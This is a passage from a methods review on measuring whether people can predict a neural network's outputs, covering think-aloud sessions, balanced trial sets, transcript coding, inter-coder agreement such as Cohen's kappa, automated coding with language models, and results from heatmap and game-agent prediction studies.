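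The order of the questions matters because a question can reveal what the researcher is studying. An expert who is asked "Does this label depend on the snow?" learns that snow may matter, so this question has to come after the prediction. But that only works for the first photograph, because by the second the expert already knows the researcher is interested in snow. It is safer to collect all the output predictions and correctness judgements first, and then go through the photographs again with the question about bias. The researcher can also ask about several features, such as snow, ear shape and fur colour, so that the snow does not stand out.

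In a task with only two labels, the correctness question may add nothing. Suppose an expert knows that the animal is a husky and predicts that the classifier will output "wolf". They have already said, in effect, that the classifier will be wrong. If $t$ is the true label, $f$ the classifier's output and $p$ the expert's prediction, then with two labels

$$p = f \quad\text{exactly when}\quad (p = t) \text{ and } (f = t) \text{ are both true or both false.}$$

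An expert who knows $t$ and answers consistently will therefore get the correctness judgement right exactly when the prediction is right, so counting both scores would count the same success twice.

An expert who mistakes the husky for a wolf may correctly predict that the classifier will output "wolf" but wrongly say that this label is correct. Here the correctness question tests whether they can recognise a husky, and it would be simpler to ask them to name the animal. With three or more labels, an expert can also be right that the classifier will make an error but wrong about which one. For example, if "malamute" were also a possible label, they might expect it for the husky when the classifier outputs "wolf".

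While the expert is working, the researcher should say as little as possible. If the expert falls silent, "please keep talking" is enough. Warren and colleagues prepared more probing prompts for their pre-test, such as "Why were you confident (or not) in your decision?", which helped them find out what people made of the interface. In a scored prediction session, such questions could change the predictions, so the researcher should save them for the final interview.

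### Choosing the trials

If the model is usually right, a random sample of inputs makes a poor test, because people can score well just by naming the animal in each image.

Suppose the snow classifier sees 100 photographs: 45 wolves in snow, 45 huskies on grass, 5 huskies in snow and 5 wolves on grass. Its snow rule gives the right label for 90 of them. A balanced set would have 25 photographs of each kind. Three simple strategies score as follows:

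| Strategy | Ordinary set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Name the animal | 90% | 50% |
| Always say "wolf" | 50% | 50% |
| Say "wolf" if there is snow, otherwise "husky" | 100% | 100% |

In the ordinary set, an expert who has discovered the snow rule would score only ten percentage points higher than someone who just names the animal, a difference of two photographs in a session of 20. In the balanced set, the gap is 50 points. The choice of set also limits how useful an explanation can appear. If explanations take people from naming the animal to knowing the snow rule, their utility on Colin and colleagues' formula is about 1.11 in the ordinary set and 2 in the balanced one.

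The balanced set crosses two properties, whether the classifier is right and whether the biased cue is present:

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier right** | Wolf in snow | Husky on grass |
| **Classifier wrong** | Husky in snow | Wolf on grass |

Hase and Bansal balanced their inputs in a similar way, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each label.

Most networks are less simple than the snow classifier and rely on a cue only some of the time, so four such cells are not quite enough. If a network labels some huskies in snow correctly, a researcher could still fill the top left cell entirely with wolves and the bottom left cell with the huskies that the network gets wrong. An expert who wrongly believed that the network always follows the snow would then score 100%. The set therefore also needs huskies in snow that the network labels correctly.

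Balancing the examples requires far more errors than the model normally makes. Ford and Keane's network was about 96% accurate, so they had to run it several times to collect enough mistakes, which then made up 43% of the trials. Participants in such a study may conclude that the model is much worse than it is. To address this, Hase and Bansal used their screening test to check that people understood how the examples had been balanced. Synthetic image sets such as Two4Two, in which researchers control the biased feature, make it easier to get enough examples of rare cases.

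The length of a session limits how many cells a researcher can divide the trials into. Naqvi and colleagues' sessions took 68 minutes on average for one model and ten questions, and the pre-test by Warren and colleagues covered six claims in about an hour. Photographs of dogs should go faster than fact-checking, but even 24 of them, divided into four cells, would leave only six in each.

### A condition without explanations

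To measure what explanations contribute, researchers need to compare predictions with and without them.

Hase and Bansal compared each participant's predictions before and after seeing explanations. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement to the explanations, but studying the examples a second time could have helped by itself. A group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition.

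Warren and colleagues used separate groups in their main experiment, and the group without explanations saw only a restatement of the AI's verdict and certainty. This avoids the problem of the second look but needs many participants, because differences between people can hide the effect of the explanations. With a dozen experts, a researcher can compromise by using two classifiers of similar difficulty. Each expert predicts one with explanations and the other without, and the researcher varies which classifier gets the explanations and which condition comes first.

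A condition with uninformative explanations can also be useful. If experts predict equally well with real and scrambled heatmaps, they are probably relying on something other than the heatmap. In one of Colin and colleagues' experiments, uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier than no explanations. Experts may also not notice that a display is wrong. Kaur and colleagues showed about half of their survey respondents plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real plots, but few voiced suspicion about the model or the tool, and they were about as willing to deploy the model.

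## How do transcripts become findings?

At the end of a prediction session, the researcher has a list of scored answers and perhaps an hour of recorded speech. The researcher transcribes the speech, divides it into segments and assigns each segment to defined categories, which is called coding. They can then compare what the expert said with which answers were correct. These methods come from research on other people and other material, such as students using tutoring software.

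### From recording to segments

Researchers need a record of the screen as well as the words, because an expert looking at a photograph says things like "that bit there". With timestamps, the researcher can match each remark to a photograph and see whether the expert gave a reason before or after settling on a prediction. A reason given afterwards may be a justification. False starts are also worth keeping, because "no, wait" may be the only sign that the expert has dropped an idea.

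*Segmenting the Data*, a chapter on analysing speech, recommends dividing the whole transcript into segments by simple rules before coding any of it. A researcher who does both at once can easily place a segment boundary to suit the code they already have in mind.

Segments can be long or short. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) merged everything a student said between two logged actions, such as trying an answer or asking for a hint. The equivalent in a prediction session would be everything an expert says about one photograph before predicting its label. But an expert can raise an idea and then drop it while discussing a single photograph. Segments of about a clause each keep these two steps separate, as long as the coder can see the neighbouring clauses, because a clause like "no, not that" can't be coded on its own.

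### A coding scheme for talk about a model

The scheme below would work for the snow classifier. A coder makes five decisions about each segment. The quotations are invented.

| Decision | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which cue does the speaker cite? | Background, muzzle, ears, fur, other, none | "Pale at the bottom" |
| Where did the cue come from? | Input, explanation, own knowledge | "The heatmap's lit up the ground" (explanation) |
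| What happens to a hypothesis? | Raised, dropped, neither | "So it can't be the ears" (dropped) |
| Does the speaker express doubt? | Yes, no | "Would sand count, though?" (yes) |
| What is the speaker talking about? | The world, the model, unclear | "That's a husky" (the world); "it'll say wolf" (the model) |

The last decision matters most in a prediction study because it can reveal that an expert has slipped into naming the animal instead of predicting the network's answer. It is also the hardest, since "That's a wolf" could be the expert's own opinion or a shortened prediction. The codebook (the written instructions for coders) needs a rule for these cases, such as choosing "unclear" unless a neighbouring segment shows which was meant.

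Coders also need a rule for recording the source of a cue. An expert can see snow in a photograph whether or not a heatmap highlights it, so coders should record the source as "explanation" only when the expert refers to the heatmap. Otherwise, a study could credit the heatmap with something the expert would have seen anyway.

The way researchers group participants' statements can separate kinds of expertise. For example, "Huskies have narrower faces" draws on a participant's own knowledge about the world, while "these things always latch onto backgrounds" draws on their own knowledge about models.

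### Codes fixed in advance and themes built from the data

This scheme fixes its categories before anyone reads the transcripts. Researchers can also read first and build their account from what they find. Both approaches are called thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in text or speech. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke complain that journal reviewers often apply the standards of one version to all of them.

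Braun and Clarke distinguish three kinds of thematic analysis. In coding-reliability approaches, researchers settle the codes early, have several people apply them independently and measure how often they agree. Braun and Clarke's own approach, reflexive thematic analysis, has no codebook, and a single researcher may do all the work. Codes record single observations, and the researcher gradually builds them into themes. Codebook approaches fall between these two. A team shares a structured set of codes but doesn't usually treat agreement as the test of quality.

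Braun and Clarke define a theme as a pattern of shared meaning with a central idea. "Opinions about heatmaps" is only a topic, because the opinions might have nothing in common. But suppose one expert praises a heatmap for highlighting the snow, another ignores one that highlights an ear, and a third calls a similar display broken. A researcher might conclude that these experts accept a heatmap only when it confirms what they already suspected. That conclusion would be a theme, and nobody could have listed it as a code before hearing the sessions. Braun and Clarke also object to the phrase "themes emerged" because it hides the researcher's part in constructing themes.

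Fixed codes and themes support different claims. With fixed codes, a researcher can report, for example, that experts cited the background on 60% of trials with heatmaps and 35% without. With themes, a researcher can explain how experts regard heatmaps and why they ignore some of them, but not how common that attitude is or whether one display provokes it more than another. A study can also build themes from pilot sessions, then turn them into codes for new transcripts. Applying those codes to the pilot transcripts would be a weaker test, because the codes were drawn from them and are bound to fit.

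### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the same codebook to the same segments without consulting each other, their agreement shows how far the codes depend on who does the coding. The simplest measure is the percentage of segments on which they agree, but two people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

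Here $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 60 segments is about the model:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **Coder A: no** | 4 | 26 | 30 |
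| **Total** | 28 | 32 | 60 |

They agree on 50 of the 60 segments, so

$$p_o = \frac{24 + 26}{60} \approx .83$$

$$p_e = \frac{30}{60}\cdot\frac{28}{60} + \frac{30}{60}\cdot\frac{32}{60} = .50$$

$$\kappa = \frac{.83 - .50}{1 - .50} \approx .67$$

In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. These coders disagreed on 17% of segments, about a third of the 50% expected by chance. Kappa is 1 minus that fraction, or 0.66.

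Whether .67 is good enough depends partly on convention. On a widely cited scale from 1977, values from .61 to .80 count as "substantial", though its creators admitted that the divisions were "clearly arbitrary". The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, using a closely related measure called alpha, treats .667 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. The .67 is also imprecise. A common approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about .48 to .86 for these 60 segments, but it assumes that the segments are independent, which they are not if they all come from a few experts.

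Kappa can be low for a rare code even when the coders seldom disagree. Suppose both coders mark the same 2 of the 60 segments as "hypothesis dropped", each marks 3 that the other does not, and neither marks the other 52. They agree on 90% of the segments, but kappa is only about .35. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend calculating agreement on yes and on no separately. Each coder said yes 5 times, and they coincided on 2, so agreement is 40% on yes and 95% on no. Researchers would have to improve this code before using it to report how often experts change their minds.

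Researchers should report a kappa for every code, because a single average can hide differences between codes. In the tutoring study, two coders checked their agreement on 162 utterances before dividing up the rest, and their kappas for individual codes ranged from .77 to 1.00.

Researchers should also calculate agreement before the coders discuss their differences. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), three people coded how language models behave when a user pushes back. Their agreement (alpha) was .46 at first and .79 after one person ruled on the disputed cases. By the paper's own account, the higher figure mostly reflects how consistently that person ruled.

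### Should every study report an agreement score?

Many qualitative researchers think such scores are out of place in interpretive work. Braun and Clarke argue that if a researcher's background helps them notice things in a transcript, removing its influence throws away something useful. They call the demand for coding reliability "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" within reflexive analysis. For example, a researcher who has spent years in interpretability may recognise an expert's offhand remark as a reference to a known failure of heatmaps, while a second coder without that experience would miss it. If the two had to agree, they would probably settle on a shallower code that both could apply.

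In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) reviewed papers from two conferences on human-computer interaction and found that only about one in nine qualitative papers reported a score for agreement between coders. They argue that a score is unnecessary when codes are just a step towards a theory, or when coding requires hardly any interpretation, and that it can do harm by discouraging attention to complicated meanings.

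They also say that an agreement score is needed when a finding depends on how often something occurs, or when several people apply codes chosen in advance, because readers need to know that another coder would have produced similar numbers. A second coder also guards against confirmation bias, which is a danger when the coders invented the explanation method being tested.

This division seems right for prediction studies. A count such as "Experts cited the background on 7 of 12 trials" needs an agreement score. A theme about how experts regard heatmaps does not, but it needs enough quotations, including ones that don't fit the theme, for readers to judge the interpretation. Even a high agreement score shows only that the coders interpreted the transcript the same way, and they could share a misunderstanding of what the expert meant.

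Researchers still mix the two standards. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) examined how 919 publications cited the 2019 guidelines and found recurring cases that combined interpretive aims with expectations of measured agreement. They criticise "pseudo-quantitative coding practices" and want researchers to show how they arrived at their understanding.

### Right predictions and right reasons

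Once the codes are reliable enough, the researcher can compare them with the scores. *Using Think-Aloud Data to Understand Relations between Self-Regulation Cycle Characteristics* (2023) did this with students in tutoring systems, using timestamps to link what each student said to whether their next steps were correct. In a prediction session, the researcher can link the cue an expert cites to whether the prediction was right.

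Scoring a transcript requires one reason per trial, and the rule for choosing it affects the result. If a single mention of the background is enough, an expert who lists everything in the photograph will always get credit for the right reason. A stricter rule takes the last cue the expert cites before predicting, excluding any they have dropped. Trials on which the expert cites nothing need their own category so that they are not counted as wrong reasons.

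In an invented example, an expert predicts the snow classifier's labels for 16 photographs, four of each combination of animal and background. The classifier is right on 8, so always predicting the true label would score 8. The expert predicts 12 correctly and cites a cue every time. On 7 of those 12, the expert cites the background, which is what the classifier uses.

| | Cites the background | Cites something else |
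|---|---|---|
| **Right prediction** | 7: knows the rule and applies it | 5: reaches the label by another route |
| **Wrong prediction** | 1: knows the rule but misapplies it | 3: shows no sign of knowing the rule |

The 7 trials in the top left cell are the best evidence that the expert understands the classifier, especially the trials, say 4 of them, on which the classifier is wrong. On the other 3, the snow rule and the animal lead to the same label, so an expert could talk about the background and still be influenced by the animal's face.

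On 4 of the 5 trials in the top right cell, the classifier labels the animal correctly and the expert recognises it from its muzzle. On the fifth, the expert mistakes a husky in snow for a wolf and predicts "wolf", which happens to be the classifier's label. All five trials are scored as successes, although the expert said nothing to suggest they knew the rule. Baer and colleagues also found this mismatch between scores and what experts said. An expert may have noticed the snow without mentioning it, so these trials don't prove that the expert was unaware of the rule.

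The example in the bottom left cell is a photograph of a wolf in deep shade. The expert mistakes the grey snow for gravel and says "no snow, so husky". They have the right idea of the classifier but misread the picture. With a less predictable network, this cell could also contain trials where the expert correctly named one influence on the output but underestimated another.

The clearest failures are the 3 trials in the bottom right cell, where the expert identifies the animal correctly and expects the classifier to do the same, but the classifier bases its answer on the ground. An explanation that worked should move trials out of this cell, preferably into the top left one. If it only moved them to the top right, accuracy would rise, but nothing the expert said would show better understanding.

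The table depends on knowing which cue the model really used. This is easy with the snow classifier. With an ordinary network, the researcher would have to change the background, run the network again and see whether the label changes. A heatmap can't replace this test, because it may misrepresent what the model used, and experts who had seen it would then be marked right for repeating its mistakes.

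Knowing the outcome can also sway a coder. A coder who knows that a prediction was right may be more willing to take "a bit light down there" to mean snow. Coders should therefore not see the classifier's labels and, where possible, should work from transcripts that stop before the prediction.

A fair report would include the fact that this expert cited something other than snow on half of the trials, and would quote one of those explanations. Reporting only that the expert "learned that the classifier relies on snow" would leave out these exceptions. Their order also matters, because if all eight came first, the expert may have worked out the rule midway through the test, whereas if they were scattered, the expert probably never settled on one account of the classifier. McDonald and colleagues suggest that researchers also describe the data on which coders disagreed, which here would probably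 include remarks like "that's a wolf".

### Can an AI system code the speech?

Coding transcripts by hand is slow, which is one reason think-aloud studies tend to be small. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated most of the work. They recruited 700 people online, without selecting for expertise, to play the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. They asked 640 participants to think aloud and gave the other 60 no such instruction. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems, and software reminded the think-aloud group to keep talking if they went quiet. The study scored participants' answers but did not ask them to predict a neural network's output.

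OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper transcribed the recordings. A language model then converted each transcript into a graph of the person's search for a solution, where each point is a set of available numbers and each line is an operation. For example, someone who starts with 2, 3, 4 and 7 and says "four times three is twelve" moves to 2, 7 and 12. Another program checked the graphs for impossible steps, such as using a number that was no longer available, and sent faulty ones back for correction up to five times.

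To test the coding, two of the researchers made graphs by hand for 50 randomly chosen trials. The researchers measured disagreement by counting the changes needed to turn one graph into another, adjusted for the graphs' size. All seven language models agreed with the humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best model came close. The humans took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code the 50 trials. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 usable trials in under two hours, for $74.

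The graphs helped explain the scores. People solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the rest, and the system detected no spoken attempt to divide from 47% of those who failed such a problem. Another result depended on which model coded the transcripts. With Claude's graphs, people succeeded more often when they set themselves one intermediate goal, but with graphs from two less accurate models, patterns of this kind were weaker or not statistically significant.

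Newer systems may do better. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people and a language model sorted software-engineering papers by the problem they addressed. The two people had a kappa of .62 with each other, while the model's kappas with them ranged from .64 to .80. However, titles and abstracts are much tidier than a transcript of an expert thinking aloud about a photograph.

Researchers would have to recheck such a system from scratch before using it on experts' talk about models. Whisper tends to turn silence into stock phrases such as "Thank you", and it could mistranscribe the names of interpretability methods. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 trials because the transcripts contained nothing relevant. They had enough data to do this, but a study with ten experts would not, and an expert's silence may itself be informative.

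Arithmetic also makes errors easy to catch, since a program can detect that 4 times 3 is not 14. No program can confirm that "that's a wolf" refers to the model and not the animal, so human coders would first have to show that they can agree on this themselves, then compare the system's coding with their own, one code at a time. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), an automated coder labelled reasoning steps written by AI models. Its kappa against expert coders was .81 across all steps, but .59 when every category counted equally. An overall figure could similarly hide a weak result on a rare code such as "hypothesis dropped".

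Wurgaft and colleagues gave the language model each person's submitted answer along with the transcript. In a prediction study, that would let the language model infer the expert's reason from the prediction, which would create artificial agreement in the table above. The language model should see neither the expert's prediction nor the classifier's label.

Automating the coding may not be worth the trouble with so few experts. Twelve people who each predicted 16 outputs would produce 192 trials. One person working at the pace of Wurgaft and colleagues' human coders could code them all in about 32 hours, and checking the automated system on 50 trials would take a quarter of that time.

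## How well do people predict a network's output, and can they say why?

People usually predict a network's outputs somewhat better than chance. Explanations can help them a lot, a little or not at all, depending on the task. Being able to predict a network is separate from being able to say what it is doing. In the experiments below, some participants predicted well but described the wrong rule, and others described the model better without predicting it better. Almost none of the participants were model experts, and no experiment both recorded people thinking aloud and scored their predictions.

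### Good predictions, wrong rule

The experiment by Baer and colleagues shows this gap most clearly, because the researchers knew the exact rule. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them curves that wobbled at random. Each curve contained one added peak or valley, which covered 15% of its length and could be anywhere. The curve belonged to Class A if the addition was a peak and Class B if it was a valley. The random wobble produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly pick out the added one without help.

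A heatmap on each curve provided that help. No AI or network was involved, although participants thought the heatmap came from an AI. The researchers assigned the labels by the rule above and drew heatmaps that resembled the output of a real explanation method. For one group, the highlighted stretch matched the added peak or valley, apart from some noise. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the peak or valley. This let them set how faithful the heatmaps were, which researchers can usually only estimate.

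Participants predicted the labels of 20 training curves, seeing the supposed AI's answer after each one, and then of 20 test curves without feedback. The heatmaps stayed on the screen during the test but didn't reveal the answer, because a highlighted stretch could contain either a peak or a valley. Participants did not think aloud, but afterwards they wrote down what pattern they thought the AI used.

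| Overlap of heatmap with the true feature | Mean accuracy on test curves | Named the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

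With fully faithful heatmaps, people tended either to do very well or to stay near chance, which these averages don't show. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Poorer heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the labels, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Even with the best heatmaps, many people predicted the network's output at close to chance, probably because the heatmaps showed where to look but not what to look for. Across the four groups, 23 people described only the display, saying for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas". An expert's remark that "it's using the red bit" is equally uninformative, so a coder should not count it as naming a cue.

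Predicting and naming the rule came apart in individuals. This is how the 51 people with fully faithful heatmaps divided:

| | Named the true rule | Named something else | Gave no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16 or more of 20 right** | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| **Fewer than 16 right** | 2 | 22 | 4 |

Of the 23 good predictors, 11 did not name the rule. Luck probably doesn't explain their scores, since someone guessing has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to match shapes to labels without being able to describe how, or followed a related pattern that worked most of the time. Someone who wrote that the line "goes up" in the highlighted part might have been using a rough version of the true rule, but Baer and colleagues' coders would probably have classed that as a trend and marked it wrong.

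In this group, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule were good predictors, so naming it was a fairly good sign that a person could predict. At 85% overlap, only 8 of the 17 who named it were good predictors. Knowing the rule may be less useful when the heatmap highlights part of the wrong stretch. The coding was also lenient with short answers, so a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

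People's sense of their own understanding was a worse guide to their accuracy. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group scored barely above chance. In the group with fully faithful heatmaps, 59% agreed. These ratings correlated with accuracy only in that group, and only weakly to moderately.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to experts. Experts have more words for patterns and might be better at stating the rule they are using. But they also know more stock explanations and could give one of those instead, as Nisbett and Wilson suspected experts of doing. The written question also differs from thinking aloud. It asked people to sum up their approach after 40 curves, which is harder than voicing a thought about the curve in front of them. Baer and colleagues suggest using think-aloud sessions to find out what the good predictors had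 learned.

Still, 11 of the 37 people with faithful heatmaps who failed to name the rule could predict well, so researchers should not read too much into what an expert leaves unsaid. If an expert predicts accurately but gives a wrong account of the network, the researcher should report both and not use one to dismiss the other.

### Earlier experiments with image classifiers

Baer and colleagues did not use a real network, which gave them control. Two older experiments used real image classifiers, so their tasks are more realistic but the true rule is less certain.

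Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, recruited 64 people with technical backgrounds, though not necessarily in machine learning. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar images with the network's output on them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, but nobody saw one for the photograph they were judging. Participants wrote down two or three features they thought the network responded to in each photograph, but did not think aloud.

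People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was statistically significant (p = .045) but small, at less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Showing the network's numerical scores for the examples had no significant effect, and neither kind of help made people more confident.

The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people wrote than on their predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues separated features that a heatmap could highlight, such as ears or legs, from general properties of the image, such as colour or blur. The first kind made up 83.9% of the features mentioned by people with heatmaps and 54.6% of those mentioned by people without them. The predictions suggest that the heatmaps changed people's understanding less than the written reasons alone might imply. Part of the difference in the reasons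 may arise because people write about whatever a display draws their attention to. The experiment also did not establish that the network relied on legs or ears.

Participants also expected too much of the network. They predicted that it would be right 67.3% of the time, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9% of the time. They predicted 79.4% of its outputs correctly when it had detected a real animal, 46.9% when it had detected one that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it had missed one. (The paper's conclusion puts the last two figures at 49.2% and 43.8%, possibly counting only people who saw heatmaps.)

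The choice of photographs makes these scores hard to interpret. None of the 14 showed the network correctly reporting that an animal was absent, so its answer was "yes" for 10 of them. A participant who always predicted "yes" would have scored 71%, well above the average with heatmaps. Alqaraawi and colleagues acknowledge that without any correct "no" answers, they cannot draw firm conclusions about how well people predict errors.

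Colin and colleagues tested six heatmap methods on three tasks, avoiding some of these problems. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed results from 723 after screening. Each person did one task under one condition, in three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new images shown without heatmaps. Participants could look back at the examples but did not think aloud.

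In the first task, a classifier used the background to tell wolves from huskies. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, a standard image network sorted kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. It had misclassified half of the images that people saw. The table shows accuracy in the last round. The "uninformative" heatmaps marked eye-catching parts of the picture and were unrelated to the network.

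| Task | No heatmaps | Uninformative heatmaps | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% |

Picking the best of six methods after the fact slightly overstates how much heatmaps help, but the benefit did differ between tasks. Three methods significantly improved predictions for wolves and huskies, and three did so for leaves, while none did for foxes. The method that scored 62.6% in the last round had scored exactly 50% in the first.

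No method was best throughout. Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, was the most useful for finding the background bias. Saliency, a much older method that marks the individual pixels to which the output is most sensitive, was among the least useful for that but among the best for leaves. Only SmoothGrad significantly helped with both. An expert's success with a heatmap on one classifier is therefore weak evidence of how they would do with the same kind of heatmap on another.

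Colin and colleagues investigated why heatmaps failed on the foxes. The highlighted regions looked much alike in the two species, so knowing where to look helped little. Across methods and tasks, heatmaps were less useful the more similar these regions looked. The heatmaps for the foxes were no less faithful by a standard measure, and no more complicated, than those for the other tasks. Similarity is a plausible explanation, but three tasks are too few to separate it from everything else that made the foxes hard.

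Colin and colleagues found no sign that more faithful methods were more useful, and if anything found the reverse, while Baer and colleagues found that faithfulness mattered. These results may be compatible, because the six methods Colin and colleagues compared also differed in how their heatmaps looked, and any of those differences could have hidden an effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlighting, and by large amounts. Their results suggest that people predict poorly when a heatmap is badly misplaced, but leave open whether small improvements in faithfulness help users.

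### Predicting an agent's next move

Researchers at Oregon State University have run several studies of a different kind of prediction, in which people predict the moves of game-playing agents built on neural networks. A game-playing agent is a program that chooses one move after another, and people who know the game have their own ideas about which moves are good.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course. They were not experts on the agent, but 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four areas of a map, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damaging friends. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did, with heatmaps, with bars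 that showed how many points the agent expected from each type of consequence, with both, or with neither.

At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. But their predictions were not consistently better, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. Baer and colleagues' good predictors showed the reverse pattern, since they could anticipate the answer but not describe the rule.

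Accuracy depended heavily on the situation. At four decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted the target, so explanations could do little to improve accuracy. At three others, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. One person without explanations correctly chose a target because it was the weakest enemy, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. People with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

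Participants had the most trouble predicting the agent's decisions when it did something a sensible player wouldn't. At one point, 77% predicted wrongly, mostly because they expected the agent to attack an enemy tank that was weak or was threatening a friend, but it attacked a different enemy. Their written reasons show that they were working out what they would do themselves, much as someone predicting an image classifier's output may simply name the animal in the picture. Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over such different situations cancels out real effects, and their results support this.

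Marking predictions right or wrong becomes less informative as the number of possible moves grows. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked 86 students from outside computer science to predict an agent's moves in a game like noughts and crosses, played on a board of 36 squares. Participants made four predictions and typed a reason for each, but did not think aloud. On the four predictions, 10, 3, 3 and 80 participants named the exact square. Because nearly everyone was wrong on the first three and right on the fourth, these scores could not show whether any explanation had helped.

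Koujalgi and colleagues therefore give partial credit. The agent assigns every square a value, its estimated chance of winning minus its chance of losing. One of their measures is the difference in value between the square it chose, $\hat{a}$, and the square the participant predicted, $a_i$:

$$LV(\hat{a}, a_i) = V(\hat{a}) - V(a_i)$$

Suppose the agent values its chosen square at .40. Someone who predicted a square valued at .38 loses only .02, while someone who predicted one valued at .05 loses .35, though the usual scoring marks both as wrong. Another measure gives an "A" to anyone who picks one of the agent's four highest-ranked squares. Nearly all of the second and third predictions were good on this measure, though nearly all were wrong under the usual scoring. People had picked squares that the agent ranked highly, but not first.

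A high partial-credit score may reflect skill at the game rather than knowledge of the agent. If the agent plays well, other good players will tend to choose squares it rates highly, even if they know nothing about how it works. Comparing people with and without explanations would help, as would including positions where the agent habitually plays differently from good players.

Another study from the same university comes closer to an expert think-aloud session. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapted a method the US Army uses to review exercises. Eleven students who knew strategy games thought aloud while assessing an agent in a custom game built on StarCraft II. Their expertise was modest, as only 46% had ten hours' experience of such games. Every third round, a researcher asked what they thought should happen next, then what had happened and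 why, and gave them a diagram of the moves the agent had considered.

The researchers did not report whether the predictions were right. Scoring them would be difficult because participants could have read the question, "What do you think should happen in the next round(s)?", as a request for either a forecast or advice. One participant said the diagram made it easier to predict the agent's next move, but this can't be checked without scores. A second study, in which 22 students wrote their predictions instead of speaking them, also did not report accuracy. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their work shows little or nothing about whether people's ideas of the agent were accurate.

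Several of the eleven participants were sure that the agent had a long-term plan, and one felt "certain" that it was trying to destroy a particular enemy base. The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so the diagram could not have shown them such a plan. If the researchers had scored predictions, they could have checked whether this belief led people to wrong answers or happened to give the right ones anyway.

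A similar study shows how readily people assume a mechanism behind the behaviour they see. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), experienced players worked in pairs and thought aloud about a human StarCraft II player whom the researchers had labelled as an AI. Participants generally believed the label, and one reasoned that the player "must have been programmed to spam". This remark probably reflects what the participant was thinking, even though there was no program. Participants made no scored predictions.

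### Predicting a chatbot's character

A chatbot's exact output is hard to predict because it is a stretch of text rather than a label or a move. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) instead asked people to predict its general character. Their 80 participants, recruited online in the United States without regard to expertise, each wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves. The prompt was for an emotional-support chatbot that ran on a small version of Llama, Meta's open language model. Participants did not think aloud. Before talking to the chatbot, they predicted, on scales from 0 to 10, how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and toxicity.

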